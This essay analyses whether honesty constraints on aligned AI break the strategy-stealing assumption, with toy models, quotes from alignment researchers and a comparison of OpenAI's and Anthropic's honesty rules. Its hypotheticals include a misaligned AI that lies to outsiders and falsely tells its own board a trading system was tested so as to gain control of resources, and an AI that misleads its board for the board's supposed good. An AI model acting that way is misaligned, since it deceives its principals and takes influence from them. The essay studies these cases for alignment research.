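# Honesty constraints as a breach of the strategy-stealing assumption

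## The argument that aligned AI can copy any route to influence

The strategy-stealing assumption is a premise in AI alignment, the field concerned with building AI systems that work for the people they serve. It applies to a future in which many powerful AI systems compete for influence, most of them working for people and a few pursuing their own aims. It holds that whatever an AI with its own aims does to gain influence over the long-run future, people with AI on their side can do something similar and gain about as much. Deception is a difficult case because, if the AI systems that work for people are not allowed to deceive anyone and their rivals are, the rivals have a way of winning trust and authority that honest systems cannot copy. How much this weakens the assumption depends on how the original argument works and how much room it leaves for exceptions.

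In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019) introduced the assumption that for every strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans can use an analogous strategy to capture a similar amount of "flexible" influence. "Unaligned" is an older word for what most writers now call misaligned. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) defined an AI as aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. This definition concerns motive rather than competence, so an assistant that buys apples because it thinks its employer likes apples is aligned even if the employer prefers oranges. A misaligned AI pursues aims that its people do not share. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gave the stock example of a system that wants a lot of paperclips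 in the long run while humanity wants to flourish. An AI's principal is the person or body it acts for, which may be a single user or a whole government.

Christiano opens with a case in which unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. One would hope that, in expectation, at least 99% of the universe's resources then end up serving purposes that humans like. The argument for this hope relies on symmetry. The humans can be divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If each group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, as the strategy-stealing assumption implies, all hundred parties should end up with equal influence, and humans should still hold 99% of the total.

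Christiano treats the future as something that can be divided into percentages because present decisions do little to change which outcomes are possible in the long run, which depends mostly on distant stars. Settling space sooner would bring in somewhat more resources, but present decisions shift the date by decades, while astronomical events take many millions of years. He also expects powerful groups to reach roughly efficient bargains eventually, though he grants that bargaining can fail. Short of extinction, then, present decisions mainly affect how much weight each set of preferences carries in the bargain.

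The influence needs to be "flexible" because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run. An AI that wants paperclips can plan for them directly, but a plan that locks in one particular future is of little use to humans. They need money, computing power, standing or other means whose use they can decide later. In the discussion under his post, Christiano gave the example that a person might tell an AI to make them money and make sure they stay in control of the company and its profits.

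Influence of this kind can take more than one form. In *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf*, Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, gives the example of a sun that will turn either green or blue in ten years. Nobody knows which, and each solar panel absorbs only one of the two colours. A user with no opinion about the sun can still avoid falling behind if their AI matches the overall split of purchases. If 60% of the panels that everyone buys absorb green light, the AI spends 60% of the user's panel budget on green panels and 40% on blue. A user with a twentieth of the world's panel budget then owns a twentieth of the working panels whichever colour the sun turns. Taylor generalises this to a strategy in which the AI estimates what kinds of power an unaligned AI would try to acquire and acquires the same kinds for the user.

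The name comes from a proof about board games such as Hex, in which two players take turns colouring hexagons and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite sides. John Nash observed that the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move, which never hurts, and then "steal" that strategy to win (Bodwin and Grossman, 2019, *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*).

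### Taylor's sharing game

Christiano's symmetry argument is Taylor's, and she proved it for a simple class of games. There are n players. Each picks one action, and all of them pick from the same menu. The game then divides a single prize. Player i receives a share sᵢ, which may depend on everybody's action and also on some unknown fact about the world, X (the future colour of the sun, say). No share is negative, and the shares always sum to one:

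s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ = 1

The game is symmetric if a player's share depends only on what the players do, not on who they are. If Ann and Bob swap actions, they also swap shares, and everyone else's share stays the same.

Each player belongs to exactly one coalition. A coalition's policy is a rule, possibly a random one, for choosing every member's action, and the coalition's payoff is the expected total of its members' shares. Taylor's Theorem 2 applies to any coalition that contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than 1. For any policies the other players adopt, such a coalition has a policy that earns at least (k − 1)/k of the prize in expectation, whatever X turns out to be.

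The proof treats everyone outside the majority as one minority with m members. The majority splits into k − 1 groups of m players, and any players left over can do anything. Each group follows the minority's own policy, making any random choices independently. All k groups, including the minority, are then the same size and behave the same way, so by symmetry they have equal expected shares of the prize. Those shares cannot add up to more than the whole prize, so the minority's is at most 1/k, and the rest goes to the majority.

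With k = 100 this becomes Christiano's opening case. Of 1,000 players, 10 are unaligned AI systems and 990 are humans or AI systems working for humans. The 990 form 99 groups of ten, and each group copies the unaligned ten. All 100 groups then have equal expected shares of the prize, so each group gets 1% in expectation and the 990 together get 99%.

One might object that a small group can keep secrets more easily than a large one, so the minority could spy on the majority's plans while hiding its own. The proof partly allows for this. The majority does not have to coordinate in secret as a single group of 990, because no imitating group needs to share a secret, or a source of random numbers, among more players than the minority does.

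The guarantee cannot be improved in general, and it is sometimes slightly worse than proportional. Suppose five players each pick red or blue, and those who picked the less popular colour split the prize. Two of the players team up and always pick one of each. If the other three all choose blue, the lone red player wins the whole prize for the pair. If the three split two to one, the winning colour has one member from each side, and each side takes half. So three of the five players, 60% of the total, can get no more than 50% of the prize, which is what the theorem guarantees them with k = 2. The shortfall comes from the leftover player, who has no full group to join, and it shrinks as the minority gets smaller. A majority can also get more than its proportional share. In a game where players name a number and those who named the most popular number split the prize, a majority that secretly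 agrees on a random number takes nearly everything.

The more serious limits are in the model's assumptions. All players have the same options, and the rules don't depend on who is playing. The majority must also know the minority's policy in order to copy it. Hex has a related difficulty. Nash proved that the first player can win, but his proof doesn't give a winning strategy, and Bodwin and Grossman proved that finding the winning opening move is computationally intractable, under standard assumptions, in a broad class of similar games. Real strategies also depend on a player's circumstances. "Buy the land next to my factory" is no use to someone whose factory is elsewhere. Taylor suggested treating an action as a way of turning one's own circumstances into a plan for gathering resources, but she left open how anyone would infer this from a rival's behaviour. The theorem is therefore conditional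 on the model's assumptions. The strategy-stealing assumption is the further, empirical claim that competition over the real future is close enough to a symmetric game.

### What copies easily and what does not

The claim that aligned AI can copy any route to influence is most plausible for money. If an unaligned AI finds a profitable business, an aligned AI can run the same business with the same methods, and the only difference is who gets the profit. Christiano thinks the same holds for most kinds of resource gathering, because resources are useful to their owner whatever the owner's ultimate goals are.

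Strategies that work through allies are a little harder to copy. Someone might gain influence by preferring to do business with people who share their values. Others can do the same, but only if their values are at least as common, since otherwise they will find fewer partners. A majority can therefore copy a minority that uses this strategy, though not vice versa, which is good news for the 99% case.

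Unlike a business plan, which makes money in the same way for any owner, some manoeuvres work only for one set of values, so people with other values cannot copy them. Christiano's example is a parliament with obscure rules, in which a procedural move advances one cause and has no equivalent for the opposing cause. The losing side might respond at the level of the whole group, by keeping open the option of replacing the parliament with one that has fairer rules, but Christiano is not sure that even this would work.

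### A good enough approximation

Christiano admits that he has no clean argument for the assumption. He treats it as a plausible default and lists eleven ways it could fail. He thinks the most important is a failure of alignment. If people can build powerful AI but cannot align it, then "build a very smart AI" is a good plan only for those who want what such systems happen to want. Other failures arise because some parties can make threats that others cannot, or have less to lose. An AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague, which endangers humans far more than it endangers the AI. A small faction might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half of it, and a majority that wants the world to survive cannot credibly make the same threat. Deception is not one of the eleven, though a brief remark about agents without scruples comes close to it.

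Christiano thinks strategy-stealing "isn't really true" but is close enough that one can mostly act as if it were, and then consider the failures one at a time. In one failure he lists, an unaligned AI devotes all of its 1% to influencing the future, while humans, who also care about the present, devote only a tenth of their 99%. The AI then has 1 unit against the humans' 9.9, so its share rises from 1% to about 9%. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage that doesn't change the basic dynamics, and he adds that a majority could recover some of it, for instance by taxing savers. He also points out that a large coalition need not rely on imitation, since it can stop a minority from doing something harmful.

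Wei Dai, a frequent participant in these debates, replied that even a one-time advantage could deprive humanity of much of the potential value of the universe. He also thought "assumption" was a misleading word for something that researchers would have to work to make true. Christiano answered that he had meant it as a premise for other arguments, and agreed that the research goal should have a better name. Some readers would drop the assumption altogether because of the same eleven failures, but that seems premature because a list of failures does not show how large each one is. An advantage that lifts a rival from 1% to 9% and then stops is very different from one that keeps growing.

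### What counts as deception

Judging how large the failure is when the uncopied strategy is deception requires a definition of deception, which covers more than lying. On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to lie is to tell another person something one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. A child who lies about having no homework has lied even if the parent sees through it. To deceive is to cause a false belief on purpose, by any means, so an attempt that fools nobody is not deception.

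Some deception uses only true statements. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week. She answers truthfully that he has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, but does not mention that she went out with him the night before. Philosophers and psychologists call this paltering. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) treats it as distinct from lying, which uses false statements, and from deceiving by omission, which is passive.

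Actions can also deceive. The encyclopedia borrows a case from Kant in which a householder packs a bag as though leaving on holiday, in order to catch a thief. Silence can deceive too, as when the seller of a used car sees that the buyer takes the worn gearbox for a new one and deliberately lets the mistake stand. The philosopher Joseph Ellin, in a passage reproduced in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, counts withholding information as deception only where it misleads the other person into a false conclusion. Openly declining to answer a question is therefore not deception in itself.

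An honesty constraint is a rule that an AI may not lie or deliberately create false beliefs, even when doing so would serve its aims. Alignment doesn't imply this rule, because on Christiano's definition an aligned AI tries to do what its principal wants, and a principal may well want a competitor misled. The scope of the constraint varies between versions. Under a strict version, a sales agent could refuse to disclose its lowest acceptable price but could not invent a second bidder to push the offer up, even if the buyer's agent had just told a similar lie.

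## How a ban on deception breaks the argument

Taylor's proof depends on a step in which each majority group copies the minority's policy. Suppose the minority's policy is to sell a decent product and invent glowing customer reviews for it. An AI under a strict honesty constraint can copy the product but not the reviews, so the step fails.

### The step that fails

In *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, Taylor gives all players the same set of actions and remarks that different sets would be possible "but it doesn't matter". That is true for the basic definition of the game, since shares can sum to one even when players have different actions available, but the theorem also requires symmetry. If Ann may lie and Bob may not, they cannot always swap actions, so they are no longer interchangeable.

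One could instead give both sides the same set of available actions and treat the constraint as Bob's decision never to take some of them. The game is then still symmetric and the theorem still holds, but it guarantees only that the majority has a policy that earns 99%. That policy involves lying, so a majority that refuses to use it has no guarantee of earning 99%.

A simple game shows how much a majority could lose if it must be honest. Each player either lies or tells the truth, and the liars split the whole prize (if everyone makes the same choice, everyone shares equally). This game meets all of Taylor's conditions. A 99% majority that is free to lie will get at least 99% of the prize, but if its members must tell the truth, a single liar takes everything. If the rule is reversed so that the truth-tellers split the prize, a lone liar gets nothing. Without the copying step, the theory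 therefore allows the deceiver any share from nothing to the whole prize. The proof certainly no longer applies, but how much the majority loses is an empirical question.

Knowing more about the rival would not repair this step of the argument. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an unsigned essay, distinguishes strategies that people cannot conceive of from strategies that they cannot carry out. Its example is a hedge fund that has no competent engineers and so cannot copy the machine learning model that earns a smaller rival high returns. The fund could copy the model if it had the rival's source code and data. The rule would still forbid an honest AI to copy a rival's lie, even if the AI knew exactly what the rival said and had the skill to say it.

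An honest AI may still be able to use part of the strategy. In the discussion under his post, Christiano said an aligned AI would use whatever procedure its rival had used to find its strategy. He did not suppose that it would watch the rival and imitate each move. An honest AI can run the same search and discard the deceptive plans. It loses only the difference between the best plan and the best honest plan, which may be much less than what the lie would gain. For example, a company that cannot invent reviews can still improve its product and collect real ones.

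### Ninety-nine honest units and one deceiver

To put numbers on the breach, divide the world's resources into 100 equal units. People whose AI must be honest hold 99 of them, and a misaligned AI that may deceive holds the last one. Suppose that deception lets the misaligned AI take f times as much future influence as an honest unit does. Its share is then

f / (99 + f)

If f is 1.5, the deceiver gets 1.5/100.5, or about 1.5%. If f is 10, it gets 10/109, or about 9%. To get half of everything, it would have to take 99 times as much as an honest unit. Deceivers that start with more need a much smaller advantage:

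| Deceiver's take per unit, relative to an honest unit (f) | Final share, starting from 1% | Final share, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 1.5% | 14% |
| 2 | 2% | 18% |
| 10 | 9% | 53% |
| 99 | 50% | 92% |

These figures describe a single division of the prize, and say nothing about whether the deceiver can repeat its gain.

Deception probably helps much more in some contests than in others, so it is a mistake to treat all influence alike. Suppose that a tenth of all influence depends on winning people's trust and the rest comes from methods that anyone can copy. A deceiver that would otherwise hold 1% of all influence, but has a tenfold advantage in the trust-based part, takes 9.2% of that part and 1% of the rest, or about 1.8% overall. A large advantage in winning trust can therefore mean only a small advantage overall, unless access to the rest depends on trust.

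The factor f is a ratio, so it also depends on how much the honest units gain. If deception raises a unit's gains by 50% but a reputation for honesty raises them by 20%, f is 1.5/1.2, or 1.25. If honesty raises gains more than deception does, f is below 1 and the deceiver falls behind.

A misaligned AI might favour a strategy precisely because the majority will not copy it. Wei Dai raised this possibility under Christiano's post, with the example of an unaligned AI that runs simulations of suffering minds so that others cannot steal its strategy. Christiano replied that it was not clear to him whether this was possible. The incentive exists at least in the 100-unit world. An honest invention that raises takings by 20% helps its inventor only until the other 99 units adopt it, after which everyone is back at 1%. A lie that raises takings by only 10% gives the liar about 1.1%, and honest rivals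 cannot copy it, so the AI ends up with a larger share by lying even though the lie is less productive.

### Scruples as a competitive cost

Christiano comes closest to the problem in the eleventh failure on his list, which concerns everything people care about besides long-run influence. Its main case is humans spending most of their resources on the present, but he adds that people may also have preferences about how they acquire resources, and that an agent without such scruples could pull ahead. He thinks strong scruples probably do violate the assumption, unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous. He guesses that such complications will not matter much quantitatively, because what people want in the short term should be mostly compatible with defending themselves and gathering resources, but he is not confident.

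Applied to deception, Christiano's guess means that f is close to 1. He offers no estimate, and his main case is a weak guide here. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, a comment that sorts his list into types, attributes the eleventh failure to humans having "a lot of other preferences". Honesty fits that description, but it is less adjustable than spending. People who see they are falling behind can save a little more, but a strict rule against deception does not relax as the disadvantage grows, so the size of the disadvantage depends on how much the rival's best lie is worth.

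Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about advanced AI, mentioned the problem in a 2025 talk on whether good values can survive long-run competition. One way the assumption could fail, he said, is that a paperclip maximiser is willing to "lie, cheat, steal" and good agents are not. He spent only a few sentences on it because he was more worried about agents that want only to grow and consume resources.

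Carlsmith also distinguished two kinds of "alignment tax", meaning the competitive disadvantage that comes with making an AI good. The first arises because it may be hard to give an AI good values at all, a difficulty that technical alignment research tries to reduce. The second arises because the values themselves may be a handicap. Even if aligning AI systems took no extra effort, a system that refuses to lie might lose to one that is willing to.

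Carlsmith puts moral constraints in the second category, as part of the values, which seems right where people want honesty for its own sake. A developer might also forbid an AI to deceive because its overseers need truthful reports to check whether it is aligned. The lost influence is then part of what the developer gives up to get an aligned AI, and better methods of checking could reduce the loss. A developer who could verify an AI's aims in some other way might let it bluff in a negotiation, but people who think bluffing is wrong would still forbid it.

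Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, includes deception in a list of advantages that out-of-control AI would have over good AI. Such AI could steal resources, manipulate people and institutions through lies and disinformation, and cause wars, pandemics or blackouts. It also wouldn't have to coordinate many humans who disagree with one another. A commenter, Max Ra, asked whether out-of-control AI would therefore have the advantage overall. Max Ra expected humans to be very hostile towards AI systems found to lie, cheat or steal, and towards any that nobody has verified to be good. Byrnes's list gives reasons to think f is above 1, and human hostility is a reason to think it is lower, perhaps below 1, but neither of them estimated its value.

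In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) present a formal model in which both effects appear, although the forbidden action is defection rather than deception. They respond to Dan Hendrycks's 2023 argument that unconstrained AI may have a competitive edge because it can behave responsibly when that is useful and still take other profitable actions. In the model, people meet in pairs and each picks an AI to act for them. A "moral" AI can only cooperate, while an unconstrained AI can cooperate or defect. Each person sees the other's choice of AI before acting. Some people are selfish, and others prefer to cooperate if they expect cooperation in return, but neither person can see which type the other is.

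Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Without AI, if willing cooperators are rare, nobody trusts anybody, so everyone defects and gets 1. When people can see that they are dealing with a moral AI, willing cooperators know that it is safe to cooperate, and both sides get 3. But selfish people can also see that the AI won't defect, so they defect and get 5.

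Removing an action from an AI can therefore win its user cooperation they could not otherwise get, while also making the user easier to exploit. Hendrycks's argument leaves out this gain in cooperation. But in Ao and Wu's baseline model, selfish people do better than cooperators, which erodes the demand for moral AI over time. Letting people refuse to deal with anyone who uses an unconstrained AI can remove the exploitation, though not in every equilibrium. Honesty has the same two effects only if others can see that an AI is honest, because people who cannot tell an honest AI from a deceptive one have no reason to treat them differently.

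### How deception differs from the persuasion failures

Two other failures on Christiano's list involve changing people's minds and are easily confused with this one. He calls one "asymmetric persuasion". Some values may be easier to argue for than others, so that a simple ideology such as "maximize the complexity of the universe" wins more converts than a subtler set of values. People with the subtler values cannot copy that success. This could happen even if everyone were honest, because advocates of the simple ideology may sincerely believe what they say.

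Deception gives an advantage even when both sides are arguing for the same thing. Two AI systems might sell the same drug for two companies. Neither has an easier message, but only one is allowed to invent trial results. The ban on deception is the problem if the honest seller would do better when allowed to tell the same lies, but something else is wrong if it would still lose.

In Christiano's other persuasion failure, "persuasion as fragility", a rival attacks an AI by manipulating the people it serves. If an aligned AI aims to do whatever Paul wants, a rival can redirect it by changing what Paul wants. A paperclip maximiser's goal doesn't depend on what anyone wants, so nobody can attack it this way. A rival could deceive Paul, but flattery or a relentless series of sincere arguments might also work. Paul could protect himself by talking to others only under tightly controlled conditions,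 though Christiano doubts that people would accept such isolation.

Isolating Paul would not solve the honesty problem. A rival can gain influence by deceiving a regulator into granting it a licence, or investors into funding it, without changing what Paul wants or even speaking to him. The failures can also compound each other, since a rival that is free to lie has more ways to manipulate Paul and to promote its ideology.

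### If the assumption is already false

Byrnes accepts that Christiano's conclusion follows if the assumption holds, but he thinks the list of failures shows that the assumption is "more-or-less totally false" and not worth further thought. He argues that unaligned AI could cause wars, pandemics and food shortages that hurt humans much more than they hurt the AI. Humans would meanwhile bicker among themselves, "hamstrung by following laws and customs and taboos", and the precautions that keep their AI systems safe would make those systems less capable.

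If Byrnes is right, the honesty constraint could matter more. Suppose his other advantages already let the misaligned unit take ten times as much as an honest one, so that it ends up with 9.2%. If deception then multiplies its takings by another 1.5, its share rises to 15/114, or 13.2%. The same factor would have added only half a percentage point if deception had been its sole advantage. If the two sides would otherwise have split everything evenly, it would move the result to 60–40. (The advantages may not multiply so neatly, as theft and lying often serve the same scheme.)

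The objection is strongest if the other failures already decide the outcome. If misaligned AI was going to get 99% anyway, a further factor of 1.5 raises that only to 99.3%, so honesty hardly matters. Byrnes's list does not establish that things are this bad, because it shows that many advantages exist but not how large they are.

Honesty also differs from most of the list because people choose it. They could let their AI systems deceive in some circumstances, but they can't choose to be immune to an engineered plague. Whether they should allow deception depends on how much honesty disadvantages them, and that question remains open even for someone who rejects the assumption.

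### If the contest is not over a fixed prize

Wei Dai objects to the theorem's other main premise, that the players divide a fixed prize. Most real contests, including technological races, can leave everyone worse off. Dai illustrates this with a game between A and B in which at most one can win. A gets 3 if it wins and 2 if B wins. B gets 3 if it wins and nothing if A wins. If both lose, both get nothing.

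A moves first and can surrender, pass or press a button. If A presses it, there is a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. If A passes, B has the same three options, and pressing the button gives B the 60% chance of winning. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

If A passes, B will press, because pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B and passing is worth 1.5. Passing is therefore worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A, while pressing is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2. So A surrenders, and B wins without pressing the button. A has the same button but cannot profit from threatening to use it, because A cares more than B about avoiding disaster.

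Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied that if people had almost completely solved alignment, the contest would be close to unit-sum for those who care mainly about the long run. They want a share of long-run resources, and there are few ways to destroy those. Dai disagreed because there could be a wasteful race to colonise space. In Dai's toy model, two players each own half a galaxy and burn some of it to compete for a second one. In equilibrium, each burns half of what it owns and they still split the new galaxy evenly, so together they end up with 1.5 galaxies instead of 2.

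Neither player in the colonisation race gains on the other, so both would welcome an agreement to stop. Carlsmith distinguishes this kind of waste from failures of the strategy-stealing assumption, in which one side gains at the other's expense, and he is more hopeful that coordination can prevent the waste. Deception could cause both, by winning the deceiver a larger share and making everyone put more effort into checking what they hear. An agreement might save that effort, but a deceiver that can get 9% by lying has no reason to stop for less.

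The honesty problem arises whether Dai or Greenblatt is right about the prize. The players in Dai's button game have the same options but want different things, whereas those in the 99-to-1 example all want as much of a fixed prize as possible but differ in what they may do. Even if Greenblatt is entirely right about long-run resources, the honest majority has no guarantee of its 99%. If Dai is right, the deceiver's share understates the damage. A deceiver that raises its share to 9.2% and destroys a tenth of the prize in the process leaves the majority with about 82% of the original prize.

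## Who is barred from deceiving, and whom they may not deceive

The 99-to-1 example assumes that nobody on the human side deceives anyone. But people lie to one another fairly often, and some would gladly have an AI do it for them. So the misaligned AI's advantage depends on how many of its rivals have to be honest, and on whom they would otherwise deceive.

### Four companies and one lie

Suppose four companies are bidding for a city contract, and each could improve its chances by falsely claiming that a neighbouring city has already signed up. The first is run by a misaligned AI, which will tell the lie if it expects to get away with it and may also lie to the company's owners about where the profits go. The second uses an AI under an honesty constraint, which will make the best case it can for the product using only true claims. The third uses an obedient AI with no such constraint, which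 tells its owner the truth but will lie to the city if the owner wants it to. The fourth uses an honest AI for its cost estimates, but the owner phones the city and tells the lie personally.

Only one of the four companies is unable to tell the lie, because of the honesty constraint. Alignment alone doesn't prevent lying, since the obedient AI is also aligned and lies when its owner wants it to.

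In his talk, Carlsmith separates labour from the values that direct it. When a parent hires a security guard, the guard supplies the labour and the parent supplies the values. The good agents in his example refuse to lie because of their own values. A developer's honesty rule instead restricts the AI's labour, and it applies even if the person giving the orders has no scruples. That person can get round the rule by switching to a less scrupulous AI or by lying themselves.

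Lying without AI help is a good substitute for AI deception in some contests and a poor one in others. A person can hold only one conversation at a time and has to remember what they told each listener, so a few human liars won't keep up with a misaligned AI that is winning influence through a million personalised messages. But a founder needs to deceive only one investor to get that investor's money, and people did this long before AI.

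If many people use obedient AI to deceive, the honesty constraint mainly moves influence from scrupulous humans to unscrupulous ones, rather than to the misaligned AI. Suppose deception doubles what a unit of resources takes, and that lies work equally well however common they become. If all 99 human units are honest, the misaligned AI, which has one unit, gets about 2%. If the people with 49 of those units use obedient AI that lies on request, the misaligned AI gets 2/150, or 1.3%, so humanity as a whole does better. But the people with the 50 honest units, who began with half of everything, end up with a third, and nearly all of what they lose goes to other people.

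### Deceiving the people an AI works for

A misaligned AI can also deceive its own principals. Suppose it falsely assures a company's board that it has thoroughly tested a new trading system, and the board gives it control of five units of resources. The AI had one unit and now has six, while humans have 94.

Suppose an aligned AI at another company tells its own board the same lie and also receives five units. Those units come from the people it serves, so the human side still has 94 in total, but its members now know less about what happens to five of those units. An aligned AI therefore cannot copy this strategy even in principle, because the strategy takes influence from the AI's principals, and an aligned AI's purpose is to gain influence for them.

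An aligned AI that deceives the board can reduce the board's influence even if it spends the five units on the board's behalf, perhaps more wisely than the board would. The argument that the board loses nothing has some force if only the final use of the resources matters, but the strategy-stealing assumption is about flexible influence. A board with false beliefs about its own trading system is badly placed to redirect what the system earns. The board also can't easily distinguish an AI that deceived it for the board's good from one that did so for other reasons. For similar reasons, researchers who study corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction and shutdown, define a corrigible AI partly as one that does not try to deceive its programmers.

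Whatever humans lose when a misaligned AI deceives its principals is therefore a loss from failed alignment rather than from honesty, because lifting the honesty constraint from other AI systems would not win any of it back. In the discussion under his post, Christiano raised a related worry, imagining people giving their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Such deception can also make the starting figures wrong. If misaligned systems that pass for aligned already control ten of the 99 "human" units, the real split is 89 to 11 before any competition begins.

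### Deceiving everyone else

An obedient AI can copy a misaligned AI's lies to outsiders. If a misaligned AI wins a city contract by inventing a customer, an obedient AI can invent one too and win the contract for its owner. This is wrong of the owner and could backfire, since the city can sue or take its business elsewhere. A system with a lot of practice at lying to customers may also become good at lying to its owner.

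Who counts as an outsider depends on whom the AI serves. If it serves a single company, almost everyone is an outsider, but if it serves humanity as a whole, the city's officials and the rival bidders belong to the group. When an obedient AI cheats another human-run company out of two units, its owner gains two, the victim loses two, and humanity's total stays the same.

Taylor's proof doesn't account for this difference. If the minority's policy is to lie to everyone, the 99 majority groups copy it and spend most of their effort lying to each other. Each group still expects 1% of the prize, so humanity still expects 99% and the guarantee holds.

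Deceiving humans can raise humanity's total influence only when the lie keeps influence away from a misaligned AI. Suppose an investor is about to put five units into a company that a misaligned AI secretly controls. An obedient AI could win the investment for a human-run competitor by inventing glowing reviews. This would leave humanity five units better off, but the AI would have cheated one of the people it was supposed to help. An honest AI could try to get the same result by telling the investor who really controls the company. Honesty puts it at a real disadvantage, though, because it needs evidence for its claim, while the obedient AI can make up a story.

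Only rival AI systems are outsiders to humanity as a whole. A government might want to bluff them about how much computing power it has, or set up a fake server with weak security to see which systems break in. But the deception may also reach humans, as when a false public announcement about computing power misleads voters.

### What OpenAI's rules remove

Two leading developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Under one of these documents, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model should not, by default, mislead users, third parties or "developers", meaning the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models. The default covers both intentionally untrue statements and deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. Because it also covers third parties, a model that follows the default will not invent a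 customer to impress the city.

This is a default, however. OpenAI ranks instructions by authority, from fixed "root" rules down through its own system-level rules, developers' instructions, and users' instructions to loose guidelines. The rule against lying has user-level authority, so a user or developer can explicitly override it, though not in ways that break a higher rule. Root rules, for example, require models to avoid breaking the law or contributing to catastrophic risks. A user could presumably tell the model to bluff in a card game, but not to commit fraud.

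OpenAI is stricter about a model deceiving its own users. The model must never try to steer a user "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", whether by psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis. An aligned AI has no use for this kind of deception, so the rule doesn't put it at a competitive disadvantage. The default against misleading third parties could reduce its influence, but principals can override that default.

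The table compares OpenAI's 2025 wording with a strict honesty constraint that has no override.

| Option | Strict honesty constraint | OpenAI's 2025 default |
|---|---|---|
| Lying to a user or a third party | Removed | Removed, unless a user or developer explicitly overrides the default |
| Misleading someone with true statements | Removed | Removed, with the same override |
| Keeping quiet towards a user | Allowed, unless the aim is to create or preserve a false belief | Removed, by default, if the information would materially change the user's understanding |
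| Keeping quiet towards a third party | Allowed, with the same limit | Allowed if it does not mislead them |
| Role-play, fiction and one-sided argument on request | Allowed | Allowed |
| Steering users towards the AI's own ends | Removed if it involves deception | Removed, even where it involves no false belief |

The rows on silence matter a lot in negotiations. An AI buying a house for a user can keep the user's highest price from the seller, but it has to tell the user if it finds out that the roof leaks.

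White lies are intentionally untrue statements, so the general wording covers them. Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, once proposed a near-absolute ban on saying anything false, with exceptions for pleasantries and for situations in which the user reasonably expects the AI not to be reliably truthful, for instance because the user asked for that. A reader objected that such a default would discourage fiction, even if "write a story" clearly counts as a request. Whether white lies are allowed makes very little difference to the balance of influence, because polite compliments don't help anyone take over an industry.

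Help with a human's own deception could matter much more. OpenAI allows most persuasion on request, and one of its examples has a user ask for an argument that Stalin was a good leader. The user knows the essay is a one-sided argument written on request, but people who later read it under the user's name may not. An AI that never lies to anyone itself can therefore still supply much of a human liar's eloquence. OpenAI also lets developers instruct a model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and accepts that the person chatting with it may not know about the instruction.

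OpenAI limits these uses by other means. Some kinds of intentional deception violate its usage policies, and it can act against the developer's account. It also commits to not allowing its models to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. OpenAI therefore refuses most clearly to support mass campaigns, which are also the form of deception that a human can least easily manage alone.

### The 2026 revision and Anthropic's constitution

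OpenAI replaced this version in October 2026 and announced the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which organises the guidance around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. Users can still explicitly override user-level principles.

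Several additions concern the relation between a model and its principals. Models must actively support attempts to oversee, correct or shut them down, and must make their actions easy to follow. OpenAI also rejects models privately deciding what someone "really" wants. A model may point out that a user could regret an angry email, but it may not treat its own prediction as the user's decision. This counts against what the AI did in the earlier example, when it misled its board for the board's own good. Another new rule forbids models to get round a prohibition by delegating, so a model that may not lie to the city cannot have another system lie for it.

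These documents describe aims that the models don't fully meet. In OpenAI's tests, the later GPT-5 models, since replaced by newer ones, scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance with the Model Spec. An AI with an honesty rule may therefore sometimes deceive people, though not necessarily when its principals would have wanted it to.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes at length the values and behaviour that the company wants its Claude models to have. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Its first priority is safety, meaning not undermining legitimate human oversight, and its second is ethical values, which include honesty. Anthropic says it cares about honesty because honesty is a core part of human ethics and because Claude has an unusual position and influence in society. Mowshowitz discusses this passage in *The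 Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*.

Anthropic uses the term "performative assertions" for things an AI says while playing devil's advocate or another character. Nobody takes these as the AI's own view, so allowing them permits role-play and debate practice without letting the AI win anyone's trust under false pretences. The constitution covers only the mainline, generally available Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that some models it builds for specialised uses do not fully fit it. People who deal with the public Claude models therefore cannot assume that every Anthropic system follows the same rules.

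### Exceptions for hostile parties

Most people who favour strict honesty still allow some exceptions. Mowshowitz's code allows games such as Diplomacy, where players have agreed that they may lie to each other, and harmless jokes that end within a few minutes. It also permits "certain forms of navigation of bureaucracy and paperwork". The listener has consented to the games and will soon learn the truth about the jokes, so these two exceptions do little to narrow the gap with a misaligned AI, which gains influence by deceiving people who have not agreed to it and may never find out.

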